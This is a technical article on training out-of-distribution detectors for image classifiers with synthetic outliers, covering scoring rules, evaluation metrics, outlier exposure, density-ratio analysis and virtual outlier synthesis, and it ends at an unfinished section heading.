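# Training novelty detectors on synthetic outliers close to the training data

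## Why detectors are trained on artificial outliers

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside what a machine-learning model was trained to handle. An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled photographs and assigns one of them to every picture it receives, even pictures that belong to none. A detector works alongside the classifier and flags such pictures for a person to look at. This is useful when a patient has a disease absent from a diagnostic tool's training records, or when a naturalist uploads a photograph of an uncatalogued species.

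Several research communities study how to detect inputs unlike the training data, but they use different names for the problem. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021) distinguishes novelty detection, where all the training data form one normal class, from open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where there are several classes and the model must also tell them apart. Methods carry over easily between these settings, and in all of them the main difficulty is that the training data contain no examples of novelty. One remedy is to create artificial outliers just outside the training data and train the detector to reject them.

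### A beagle and a house number

*Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) proposed testing a classifier of hound breeds on twelve breeds from the ImageNet photograph collection, with a different breed held back from training each time. If the beagle is held back, photographs of the other eleven breeds are the in-distribution (ID) data. A photograph of a beagle is a near-OOD input because the fur, the lawn and the camera are much like those in training, and only the class is new. A house number photographed from the street is a far-OOD input because it hardly resembles the training photographs.

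A blurred photograph of a bloodhound at dusk is not an outlier for a classifier trained to recognise bloodhounds. Its pixels may differ from the training images more than those of a beagle, a breed missing from the training data, but the classifier should still answer "bloodhound". Researchers call a change of class a semantic shift, and a change of style, lighting or camera a covariate shift. Ahmed and Courville argue that a detector should flag changes of class and tolerate other changes, since a model that becomes less certain about an object because of its unusual surroundings is biased. They add that what counts as a change of class depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should just recognise the bed.

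The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) builds this distinction into its test sets. Its near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in class, while its far-OOD sets also differ obviously in style. In its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), Zhang, Yang and colleagues could not apply this rule to ImageNet, because its thousand classes are too varied to define what counts as close to them. They instead grouped the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, which is a little circular. Winkens and colleagues had already proposed a numerical version of the same idea, which *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) adopts. Their measure is the logarithm of the average probability, across several trained classifiers, of mistaking the outside images for a given known class, so a higher value means a nearer set.

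### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

A detector computes a single novelty score for each input and flags the input as OOD if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the system keeps the classifier's answer.

The simplest score comes free with the classifier. Its last layer computes one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. One minus the largest probability then serves as a novelty score, on the assumption that an unfamiliar dog will leave the probability spread over several breeds. A common alternative is the energy score, the negative log of the sum of the exponentiated logits:

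E(x) = −log( exp f₁(x) + exp f₂(x) + … + exp fₖ(x) )

A higher energy score suggests an OOD input. The score reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. For example, adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy score by 5 but doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

Two metrics summarise how well a score works, and we can compute both from ten invented scores. Suppose five photographs of known hounds score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.60. Three of beagles score 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50, and two of house numbers score 0.80 and 0.90.

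AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Five OOD and five ID images make 25 pairs. The beagle at 0.20 scores higher than three of the known hounds, the other two beagles each score higher than four, and the two house numbers each score higher than all five. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

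FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five known hounds, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be just above 0.60. The detector then accepts all three beagles and rejects both house numbers, so FPR95 is 60%. Most of the error comes from the one hound photograph that scored 0.60. If it had scored 0.30, AUROC would rise to 92% and FPR95 would drop to 20%.

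The pooled figures also don't show that all the errors involve the beagles. The toy detector is perfect on the house numbers alone, but on the beagles alone its AUROC is 73% (11 of 15 pairs) and its FPR95 is 100%.

Papers compute FPR95 in different ways. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, then count the false alarms among ID inputs, which gives 40% on the toy set instead of 60%. Ahmed and Courville object to AUROC itself because it doesn't account for how rare novel inputs are. If one photograph in a thousand shows an unknown breed, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. They instead report average precision, which falls when false alarms outnumber correct detections.

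### Why a classifier can be confident about anything

Ordinary training does not constrain what a hound classifier outputs for an image of a house number, because the training loss compares predicted probabilities with correct labels only on the training images.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a very common type of network can become almost certain of its prediction on inputs far from the training data. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an image x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, the scaled image eventually enters one region and never leaves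 it, because the regions are convex and finite in number. The gap between the largest logit and each of the others then grows linearly with α, so the softmax probability of the leading class tends to 1, even if the softmax is rescaled afterwards. The proof requires only the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear part within a region.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not strictly apply to real images, because their pixel values are bounded. However, they still measured high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, gave its top class an average probability of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.800 on house numbers and 0.825 on noise. A classifier with no basis for choosing among ten classes should give each a probability near 0.1.

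Remedies exist for the extreme case of inputs very far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds one specially constructed class to the output and proves that, far enough from the training data, this class outweighs all the original ones. This guarantee doesn't cover inputs closer to the training data, such as a beagle.

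### Why the beagle is harder

Training rewards any feature that separates the eleven known breeds, and a beagle has many of those features. Its ears and coat may look like a basset hound's. No training label depended on what sets a beagle apart, so training didn't push the network to learn it. In an extreme case described by Ahmed and Courville, only one kind of animal in the training set has fur. A classifier can then do well by using fur texture alone, but it will mistake any other furry animal for the one it learned.

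In their experiment on hound breeds, the classifiers named the known breeds correctly 85% of the time, but the softmax score was a weak signal of novelty. It found the breed held back from training with an average precision of only 23.9%, where random scores would reach 8.3%.

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) noted in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that several methods came close to 99% AUROC at separating house numbers from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. When the outliers came from CIFAR-10, whose classes are different but similar in kind, the best result was about 85%. Fort and colleagues raised it to 96% with a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, though the pretraining data very likely included cars, cats and frogs, which are among the CIFAR-10 classes. They also tried the task themselves and estimated their own AUROC at 96%.

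Better scoring methods have limited benefit, and on ImageNet they help less with near-OOD than far-OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% near-OOD and 85.2% far-OOD AUROC there for the plain softmax score. ASH, among the strongest scoring methods they tested on the same network, reached 78.2% and 95.7%. Far-OOD inputs are not always easier to detect (with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the softmax score reached 77.8% on the far sets and 80.3% on the near sets), but near-OOD errors are large on every benchmark. *RankOOD* (2025) reports near-OOD FPR95 values of 48% to 55% for the softmax score on three standard ID datasets. A better score can do little if the network never learned features that distinguish a beagle, so the obvious next step is to change the training.

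### Outlier exposure and its price

Hendrycks and colleagues did this in the most direct way. Their method, outlier exposure (OE), trains the detector on real auxiliary outliers as well as on the ID data. For a classifier the loss has two parts:

−log p(y | x) + λ · H(u, p(· | x′))

Here x is an ID image with label y, and x′ is an outlier. The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second term, H is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the outlier and the uniform distribution u, which is smallest when every class gets the same probability. The weight λ was 0.5 in the image experiments. A hound classifier trained this way learns to identify the breed in images of known hounds and to spread its probability evenly across the breeds for an outlier such as a teapot.

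Training with web images as outliers lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5%, averaged over test sets excluded from the training outliers. It also helped with some inputs that looked nothing like those outliers. For example, a house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs became better at rejecting emojis.

Outlier Exposure (OE) requires someone to find and clean an auxiliary set of outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, and had to remove every picture that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets. The collection's resolution was too low for work on larger images, so they needed another. The auxiliary set must also be varied. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved at detecting outliers when the only outliers it saw in training came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

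Cleaning the outlier collection is difficult. For the hound classifier, an unlabelled web collection will contain bloodhounds, and training on them as outliers makes the classifier less confident about a breed it should recognise. Any beagles left in undermine the test, because the detector has then already been trained on the breed that is meant to be new to it. Zhang and colleagues found this flaw in the first version of their benchmark. To fix it for the CIFAR datasets, they started with 800 ImageNet classes and removed 203 that were too close to CIFAR's. They provide no outlier training set for full ImageNet because it is hard to find images that don't overlap with any of the test data. A laboratory with unusual images, such as micrographs of bacterial colonies, may have no suitable collection to start from.

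### Making the outliers instead

Synthetic outliers avoid the search and, unlike a downloaded collection, let researchers control how far the outliers are from the training data. A detector can tell a teapot from a hound by crude shape and colour statistics, so it learns little about the boundary of the hound class by rejecting teapots. An outlier that is almost a hound forces the detector to draw its boundary close to the training data, where a beagle would fall. Hein and colleagues saw the limits of distant outliers when they trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise. The network became far less confident on images of house numbers, but not on the more similar images in CIFAR-100.

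The methods differ mainly in where the outliers come from:

- Feature sampling draws artificial points in feature space, the space of vectors that the network computes just before its final layer, at the edge of the region that a known class occupies.
- Mixing blends two or more training examples into something that belongs to no single class.
- Image transformation turns, cuts or rearranges a training image until it no longer counts as a normal example.
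- Some researchers train an image generator, such as a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a diffusion model, on the normal data alone and steer it towards imperfect or borderline images.
- Others take a large pretrained generator and ask it for things that resemble the known classes without belonging to them.

An early test of the idea gave poor results. Lee and colleagues had trained a GAN to produce images near a classifier's decision boundary. When Hendrycks and colleagues ran that code on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and FPR95 worsened from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network with real outliers brought AUROC to 97.2% and FPR95 to 11.8%. This test was stricter than the original because Lee and colleagues had tuned a separate model for each test set, while Hendrycks and colleagues allowed one model for all of them. It was also limited to the generators of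 2018. Hendrycks and colleagues had a second finding that depends less on the generator. Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of noise and similar inputs.

Manufactured outliers can also carry traces of how they were made. Blending leaves double edges, cutting and pasting leaves seams, and generators leave distinctive textures. A detector can lower its training loss by learning these traces, an artifact shortcut, without learning anything about hounds. Hendrycks and colleagues found a related problem with text, where outliers that they had not first processed to look like the ID data gave the network easy cues and produced weaker detectors. Test sets can have the same defect, and Zhang and colleagues excluded two established ones because obvious artifacts in the images made detection trivial.

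Even without artifacts, a good result may depend on how closely the test outliers resemble the training outliers. Fort and colleagues raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 96% to 98.7% by training on just one image from each of the outlier classes they later tested. So when a detector trained on synthetic outliers close to hounds rejects a beagle, it may have learned where the known breeds end, or it may have learned what its training outliers look like, and the beagle happens to resemble them.

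## How a synthetic outlier changes what the detector learns

The simplest way to use synthetic outliers is to train a network with a single output to tell them apart from ID images. Call that output g(x), and let s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x))) convert it into a probability that x is ID. For an ID image x and an outlier x′, the binary loss is

−log s(x) − log(1 − s(x′))

The loss falls as s(x) approaches 1 on in-distribution images and 0 on outliers. A beagle appears in neither group, so its score depends on how the network interpolates between the two groups and extrapolates beyond them.

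### The optimum of the binary loss

Let p be the density of the ID data and q the density of the outliers, and suppose that training draws equally from both. The expected loss at a given input x is then proportional to

−p(x) · log s(x) − q(x) · log(1 − s(x))

A flexible enough network can choose s(x) separately at every x. Setting the derivative with respect to s(x) to zero gives p(x) / s(x) = q(x) / (1 − s(x)), and therefore

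s(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) and g(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

The detector learns g, the log ratio of the ID density to the outlier density q. An input counts as normal if it is more typical of the ID data than of the outliers, and its score changes whenever q does, even if the ID data stay the same. Giving the outliers λ times as much weight subtracts log λ from g everywhere. This moves the cut-off but doesn't change how inputs are ranked, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same, as Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

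This optimum assumes unlimited data, and Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that real training may approach it extremely slowly. The gap between the trained network and the optimum matters most where p and q are both negligible. Their ratio can still be enormous there, but such inputs contribute almost nothing to the loss whatever the network outputs, so the data barely constrain it.

### An example on a line

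Suppose each input is a single number, the ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outliers follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. The log ratio works out as

log p(x) − log q(x) = −x²/2 + 2(x − 3)² − 0.69

The table gives this score at five points, and the scores for two other choices of outliers. "Both sides" puts half the outliers around −3 and half around 3. "Uniform" spreads them evenly from −10 to 10. A positive score means the detector accepts the input as ID.

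| x | Outliers at 3 | Both sides | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 209.3 | 18.0 | −29.9 |
| −4 | 89.3 | −6.0 | −5.9 |
| 0 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | −5.2 | −4.5 | −2.4 |
| 8 | 17.3 | 18.0 | −29.9 |

With outliers only at 3, the detector correctly rejects an input at 3. But it gives −4 a far higher score than 0, although −4 is four standard deviations from the centre of the ID data. ID inputs are rare at −4, but outliers are dozens of orders of magnitude rarer, and the score depends only on the ratio between the two. Any threshold that accepts the centre therefore also accepts −4.

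A trained network would not reproduce the figure of 89.3, because only about 32 of every million ID inputs fall below −4. Its score there would depend on how it extrapolates. Logistic regression fits g as a straight line, which would slope down from the ID data towards the outliers, so it would also rate −4 as more normal than 0.

Putting outliers on both sides fixes this. The detector now accepts inputs between −2 and 2 and rejects those at −4 and 4. It still makes mistakes beyond 6 in either direction, where the outliers thin out faster than the ID data, and it gives slightly higher scores at −8 and 8 than at the centre. On a line, two clusters of outliers cover the area around the ID data, but a hound photograph can vary in thousands of directions, and a synthesis method may leave many of them uncovered.

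### Three losses that keep the classifier

The binary loss does not use breed labels. Most detectors must also classify inputs into the known classes, so their losses combine the two tasks. The optimum of each loss depends on the same quantity, r(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), the probability that an input at x came from the ID data rather than the outliers. The weights below give the ID data and the outliers equal weight overall.

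The first is the uniform-label loss of outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give each of its K classes a probability of 1/K on an outlier. If c(y | x) is the true probability of class y for an ID input at x, Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the optimal output is

r(x) · c(y | x) + (1 − r(x)) / K

The classifier's predicted probabilities become more even as outliers come to dominate. Its largest probability therefore reflects both doubt about whether the input is ID and doubt about which class it belongs to. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that names the issuing country of one-euro coins. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a perfect classifier spreads its probability evenly when shown that side. If the training outliers are poker chips, the loss trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly for them too. The largest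 probability then can't separate a poker chip from a genuine coin showing its common side, even though they look nothing alike.

An extra "unknown" class avoids this. The network gets K + 1 outputs, and training labels every outlier with the last one:

−log p(y | x) − λ · log p(K+1 | x′)

At the optimum, the unknown class gets probability 1 − r(x), and each known class gets r(x) · c(y | x). One minus the unknown probability is therefore r(x), the same score as in the binary case. An alternative score is the largest probability among the known classes, which is also lower when the classifier is uncertain which known class x belongs to.

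The third loss works on the energy score, E(x). Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, explain the score's advantage over softmax with an identity:

log of the largest softmax probability = E(x) + largest logit

In-distribution inputs tend to have lower energy but a higher largest logit, and the two partly cancel when added to give the log of the top softmax probability. In one example, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had top softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Switching from the softmax score to the energy score without retraining cut the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51.0% to 33.0%.

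Liu and colleagues regard energy as a stand-in for the density of the inputs, with low energy where data are common. Ordinary classification training doesn't enforce this, because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Their energy margin loss uses outliers to pin the level down:

−log p(y | x) + λ · [ max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))² ]

It penalises ID images with energy above m_in and outliers with energy below m_out. The CIFAR-10 values were −23 and −5, with λ = 0.1. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the optimal energy as m_out − r(x) · (m_out − m_in), which for these margins runs from −23 for a certain ID input through −14 for an even chance to −5 for a certain outlier. The ranking is again that of the binary detector. (Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, replace the margins with a logistic loss on the energy.)

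### How much the choice of loss matters

Liu and colleagues found that the energy margin loss worked clearly better than the uniform-label loss. After fine-tuning on the same web images, their CIFAR-10 detector had an average FPR95 of 3.3% with the energy loss, compared with 8.5% for the uniform-label loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues got the opposite order when they took outliers from OpenImages, a large photograph collection, with 18.6% for the energy loss and 15.2% for the uniform-label loss. However, they fine-tuned the energy model for only ten epochs and trained the other for a hundred, which put the energy loss at somewhat of a disadvantage. Across five combinations of ID data and outliers, they found only small differences between the uniform-label loss, the unknown class and a binary output trained jointly with the classifier.

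The same experiments show how strongly a pure density-ratio score depends on q. The joint binary output separated CIFAR-10 from new OpenImages photographs with an AUROC of 99.95%. On CIFAR-100, which is near-OOD for CIFAR-10, its AUROC was only 68.3%, compared with 89.6% for an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. When CIFAR-100 was the ID data and CIFAR-10 the OOD data, the joint binary output scored 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the two CIFAR sets resemble each other in framing and processing more than either resembles shrunken OpenImages photographs, so the ratio p/q is high for both.

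The uniform-label loss avoided this collapse because its score includes the classifier's uncertainty about the class. But it reached only 90.0% on CIFAR-100, hardly better than the ordinary classifier. Training on nearly nine million varied photographs improved detection of most of the other test sets but barely helped with CIFAR-100, which is close to the ID data. This is the strongest argument for manufacturing outliers closer to the ID data, since changing the loss doesn't supply the missing information.

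### The outliers define what counts as novel

The link between outliers and density ratios is older than deep learning. Practitioners were already training classifiers against artificial negatives as a rule of thumb when Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) worked out what the practice achieves in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. They treat anomalies as inputs where the data are not concentrated, and they define concentration relative to a reference measure μ, a known distribution over all possible inputs. If h is the density of the ID data relative to μ, an input x is anomalous when h(x) ≤ ρ for a chosen threshold ρ.

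To find that region, they label the ID data as positive, draw negatives from μ, and weight the two groups by 1/(1 + ρ) and ρ/(1 + ρ). The probability that an input at x is positive is then h(x) / (h(x) + ρ), which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > ρ, so the best possible classifier is also the correct anomaly detector. If μ has density q, then h is p/q. Setting ρ = 1 gives the equally weighted binary loss.

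Steinwart and colleagues emphasise that μ and ρ together model what an anomaly is, so anyone who designs synthetic outliers for the hound classifier is choosing a definition of novelty. If the outliers are hounds with scrambled body parts, the optimal detector flags inputs that are more like scrambled hounds than real ones, and it may accept a beagle whose body parts are in the right places.

Held-out ID data and samples of the reference are also enough to estimate the classification error, without any real anomalies. This is useful because h is unknown, so nobody can directly measure how well a detector has found the region where h(x) > ρ. Steinwart and colleagues prove that the classification error approaches its minimum exactly when the size of the wrongly labelled region approaches zero. But they measure that size by μ, so mistakes where the reference has no probability mass don't count.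 A detector can therefore reach the minimum error and still accept every kind of novelty that its designer left out of the reference.

Classification also doesn't require a full model of the data. Estimating the whole density means finding the boundary for every possible threshold at once, and *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) says this approach generally needs the most samples. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) extends the reduction to neural networks.

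### Why not use uniform outliers?

A uniform reference looks neutral because, when q is constant, g(x) is log p(x) plus a constant, so an input's score depends only on how common such inputs are in the ID data. In the table above, the scores in the uniform column fall steadily with distance on both sides, with no blind spot in the range covered. According to Steinwart and colleagues, many familiar density estimators, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour methods, implicitly use a uniform reference.

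Uniform sampling is difficult to use here because the region near the training data takes up a tiny share of the volume in high dimensions. On a line, half of all uniform samples land in the middle half of the range. In ten dimensions, about one in a thousand lands in the middle half along every axis. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, where the chance is about one in 10⁹²⁵. Uniform samples of pixels look like static, and no realistic number of them will include anything like a dog. A network trained on them learns to separate photographs from static, which many crude features can do, but learns nothing about the edge of the hound class.

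Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a detector to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. Training and validation loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs, and the detector separated the two perfectly, but its AUROC on seven other test sets averaged 45.9%. Generative models that estimate p(x) directly did little better. Likelihoods from one such model, PixelCNN++, gave an average AUROC of 57.1% and only 7.1% on house numbers, which means the model usually assigned a higher likelihood to a house number than to a CIFAR-10 photograph.

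Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on the units of measurement, so even a uniform reference involves a choice. Samples spread evenly over pixel brightness are not spread evenly over its logarithm, and a change of scale can therefore alter which inputs look rare under p alone. The ratio p/q stays the same because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor.

Another response to blind spots is to build a closed boundary into the detector. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2020) does this with a hypersphere classifier. Its score is s(x) = exp(−‖φ(x)‖²), where φ(x) is a feature vector, so training draws ID inputs towards the origin and pushes outliers away. In two-dimensional toy problems, the classifier enclosed the ID data, while an ordinary binary classifier left its ID region open on the side without outliers. The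 loss is the same cross-entropy, so the optimum is still p/(p + q), and any protection comes from how the network generalises from limited data.

The precaution hardly mattered on photographs. Ruff and colleagues took 30 ImageNet classes, treated each in turn as normal and the other 29 as anomalies, and trained on outliers from outside all 30. The ordinary classifier averaged 97.7% AUROC and the hypersphere version 97.3%. With only 64 random photographs as outliers, the ordinary classifier beat earlier methods. The benefit shrank quickly as those photographs were blurred, which supports their suggestion that one natural image contains informative detail at many scales. The line example therefore exaggerates how many outliers a detector of photographs needs. However, telling one object class from 29 others is easier than telling familiar hounds from an unseen kind of hound.

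### Outliers that are too far or too near

The distance of the outliers matters even when they lie in the right direction. The next table shows results on the line again, for different positions of the single cluster of outliers, with its standard deviation kept at 0.5.

| Mean of outliers | Region rejected | ID data rejected | Decision at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 to 2.29 | 34% | accept |
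| 3 | 1.89 to 6.11 | 3% | reject |
| 10 | 6.63 to 20.03 | almost none | accept |

With outliers around 10, even the ideal boundary is too loose. A trained detector may not find that boundary, because any cut-off between 4 and 8 misclassifies fewer than one in 30,000 of either group, so they all fit the data almost equally well.

Training on distant outliers also stops having an effect early. For an outlier x′, the gradient of the binary loss with respect to g(x′) has size s(x′), the probability that the detector still gives to "ID". This is 0.5 when g is 0 and about 0.00005 when g has fallen to −10. Under the energy margin loss, the outlier's gradient is exactly zero once its energy passes m_out. Under the uniform-label loss, it is zero when the classifier gives every class equal probability. Teapots and static reach this point quickly, and the network then learns nothing from further copies.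 Hendrycks and colleagues saw this when they used images distorted with noise as outliers. The classifier soon memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new OOD inputs.

Outliers inside the ID region cause different errors. In the first row of the table, the detector rejects a third of the ID data and accepts an input at 4. In the extreme case where q equals p, s(x) is one half everywhere, so the detector cannot tell ID inputs from novel ones. A synthetic "outlier" that is a good picture of a bloodhound acts as label noise, because real photographs train the network to predict "bloodhound" and the synthetic one trains it not to.

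With the uniform-label loss, if outliers are as common as ID images around an unmistakable bloodhound, r(x) is one half, and the hound classifier's optimal probability for "bloodhound" among eleven breeds falls from 100% to about 55%. Bloodhound still ranks first, so with unlimited data only the classifier's confidence would fall. With limited data, the conflicting labels can also reduce accuracy by making it harder to learn the features that separate similar breeds. Adding an "unknown" class can produce wrong answers even with unlimited data. If a photograph could equally be either of two breeds and r(x) is 0.6, each breed gets 30% and "unknown" gets 40%, so the classifier answers "unknown" even though the photograph is more likely to be ID.

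There is limited direct evidence about the effect of outliers that are too close to the training data. Du and colleagues state that earlier methods used outliers either too trivial to help or too hard to separate from the ID data, but they don't isolate the effect of the hard ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured accuracy after training with varied web images as outliers, few of which would have fallen inside a CIFAR class. CIFAR-100 accuracy was 77.2% with the uniform-label loss, the same as without outliers, and 77.6% with an unknown class. It fell to 73.5% with energy fine-tuning, although Liu and colleagues had lost only half a percentage point with the same kind of loss.

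## Sampling outliers in feature space

Feature sampling avoids the problem of random pixels by working in feature space, which has only about a hundred to a thousand dimensions. Classification training gathers each breed's feature vectors into a cluster, and a point at the edge of the bloodhound cluster can serve as an outlier even if no image produces it. The final layer can compute logits for any vector of the right length, so the usual losses also work on sampled vectors.

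The standard method of this kind is virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), by Du and colleagues. Later methods mostly keep its approach but change where the outliers lie.

### How VOS makes an outlier

Du and colleagues built VOS mainly for object detection, where a network draws a box around each object in a photograph and labels the object. VOS scores each box separately because a street scene may contain both a familiar car and an unfamiliar moose. Image classification is the special case with one box around the whole picture.

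Training runs as usual for two thirds of its length. After that, each training step also does the following:

1. It adds the new feature vectors to a queue for each class and drops the oldest, so that each queue holds the latest 1,000.
2. It computes the mean of each queue, μₖ, and a single covariance matrix, Σ, for the spread of all the vectors around their own class means.
3. For each class, it draws 10,000 vectors from the normal distribution with mean μₖ and covariance Σ, and keeps only the vector v with the lowest likelihood.
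4. It multiplies v by the final layer's weights to get logits, and computes the energy E(v) from them.
5. It adds an uncertainty loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the ordinary detection loss and updates the network.

For an outlier v and a real object x, the uncertainty loss is

log(1 + exp(−φ(E(v)))) + log(1 + exp(φ(E(x))))

Here φ is a small network that turns an energy into another number. The loss falls as φ's output increases for outliers and decreases for real objects. The paper motivates this loss with a simple count of errors, but the count's two conditions are swapped, so minimising it would raise the energy of real objects and lower that of outliers. In object detection, the energy also includes a learned weight for each class, because some classes have far more examples than others.

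At test time, the novelty score is the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−φ(E(x)))). If φ always increases with energy, this score ranks inputs in the same order as the energy itself, so any improvement comes from how training has reshaped the energy.

The late start gives the clusters time to form. Du and colleagues tested this with noisy copies of ordinary photographs as stand-in OOD data. Starting after 2,000 of 18,000 training steps gave an AUROC of 78.6%, compared with 83.4% when they started after 12,000. Shorter queues also lowered the AUROC, to 77.0% with 50 vectors per class.

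### What VOS achieved

The main experiment used PASCAL-VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 labelled classes such as people, cars and cats. The OOD photographs came from another collection, MS-COCO, and Du and colleagues checked by hand that they contained none of the 20 classes. VOS had an FPR95 of 47.53%, compared with 56.89% for the energy score on a network trained without outliers. VOS did not change accuracy on known objects. With photographs from OpenImages as the OOD data, FPR95 was 51.3% for VOS and 58.7% for the energy score.

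VOS had a smaller lead over the best alternative when the training data were driving scenes. With MS-COCO images as the outliers, its FPR95 was 44.3%, compared with 47.1% for CSI, a method that trains on rotated images, and 60.1% for the energy score. The 2.8-point gap between VOS and CSI is not much larger than the standard deviation of 2.0 points across three VOS runs.

For image classification, VOS lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average FPR95 from 33.0% to 24.9%. The six test sets contained textures, scenes and house numbers, so this result provides little evidence about how well VOS detects near-OOD inputs.

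Du and colleagues also compared ways of making outliers. The table shows their AUROC figures for PASCAL-VOC against MS-COCO, with the energy score added for reference.

| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| VOS | 88.7% |
| Random Gaussian feature vectors | 86.0% |
| None (energy score) | 83.7% |
| Images from a GAN | 83.7% |
| Background boxes, best variant | 77.3% |
| Real features with added noise | 68.0% |
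| Blends of two objects' pixels, best variant | 64.0% |

Several kinds of outlier made detection much worse than using none. Random vectors unrelated to any class gave nearly half of VOS's improvement over the energy score, so placing the outliers near the classes accounts for only part of the gain. The comparison with GANs and blending may not isolate the effect of the outliers, because the paper says that all variants used the same loss but also that the model was trained towards a uniform prediction on the GAN and blended outliers.

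Changing the loss while keeping the VOS outliers had a large effect. FPR95 on PASCAL-VOC rose from 47.5% to 49.8% with the energy margin loss and to 65.3% with an extra "unknown" class. Bitterwolf and colleagues found much smaller differences between losses when the outliers were real photographs.

Real outliers still worked slightly better. Outlier exposure with OpenImages photographs reached an AUROC of 90.2% on the same test.

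### "Low likelihood" in 1,024 dimensions

The least likely of 10,000 samples would be well outside the cluster in one dimension, but not in the 1,024-dimensional feature space used in the detection experiments.

The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the class mean after the features are rescaled so that the fitted Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. For a sample from this Gaussian, the squared distance is a sum of 1,024 squared standard normal variables, which has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 45. The distance itself is therefore nearly always close to √1024 = 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The density is highest at the mean, but the region around the mean has so little volume that samples almost never land there.

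Likelihood falls with distance, so the least likely sample is also the farthest. The table compares it with a typical sample.

| Dimensions | Typical distance | Farthest of 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 1.95 |
| 128 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 1.24 |
| 1,024 | 32.0 | 34.7 | 1.08 |

In 1,024 dimensions, a VOS outlier is only about 8% farther from the class mean than a typical sample, even though its likelihood is about 38 orders of magnitude lower. A very low likelihood therefore doesn't mean that an outlier is much farther out. Drawing more samples barely helps, since finding an outlier 20% farther from the mean than a typical sample would take about 10¹⁸ draws.

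A score based on Mahalanobis distance could still separate VOS outliers from real objects. If the features were Gaussian, only one real object in 10,000 would be as far from its class average as a VOS outlier. But VOS uses the energy, which depends on just 20 logits, each a weighted sum of the features. The outlier's extra distance is spread over all 1,024 directions, so its logits typically differ from the class average by only 8% more than a real object's do, which is far too little to tell them apart reliably.

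So if the features were perfectly Gaussian, the detector would learn almost nothing from the uncertainty loss. VOS's gains must depend on how real features differ from the fitted Gaussian, or on a side effect of the extra loss, such as lower energies for known objects. Du and colleagues don't separate these explanations.

One of their own tests also suggests that distance is not the main factor. Keeping the ten least likely samples per class instead of one brings the nearest outlier only about 1% closer to the mean. Yet AUROC on the noisy photographs fell from 83.4% to 74.3%, and FPR95 fluctuated between 54.7% and 76.3% as they kept more samples.

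### Nearest neighbours and Markov chains

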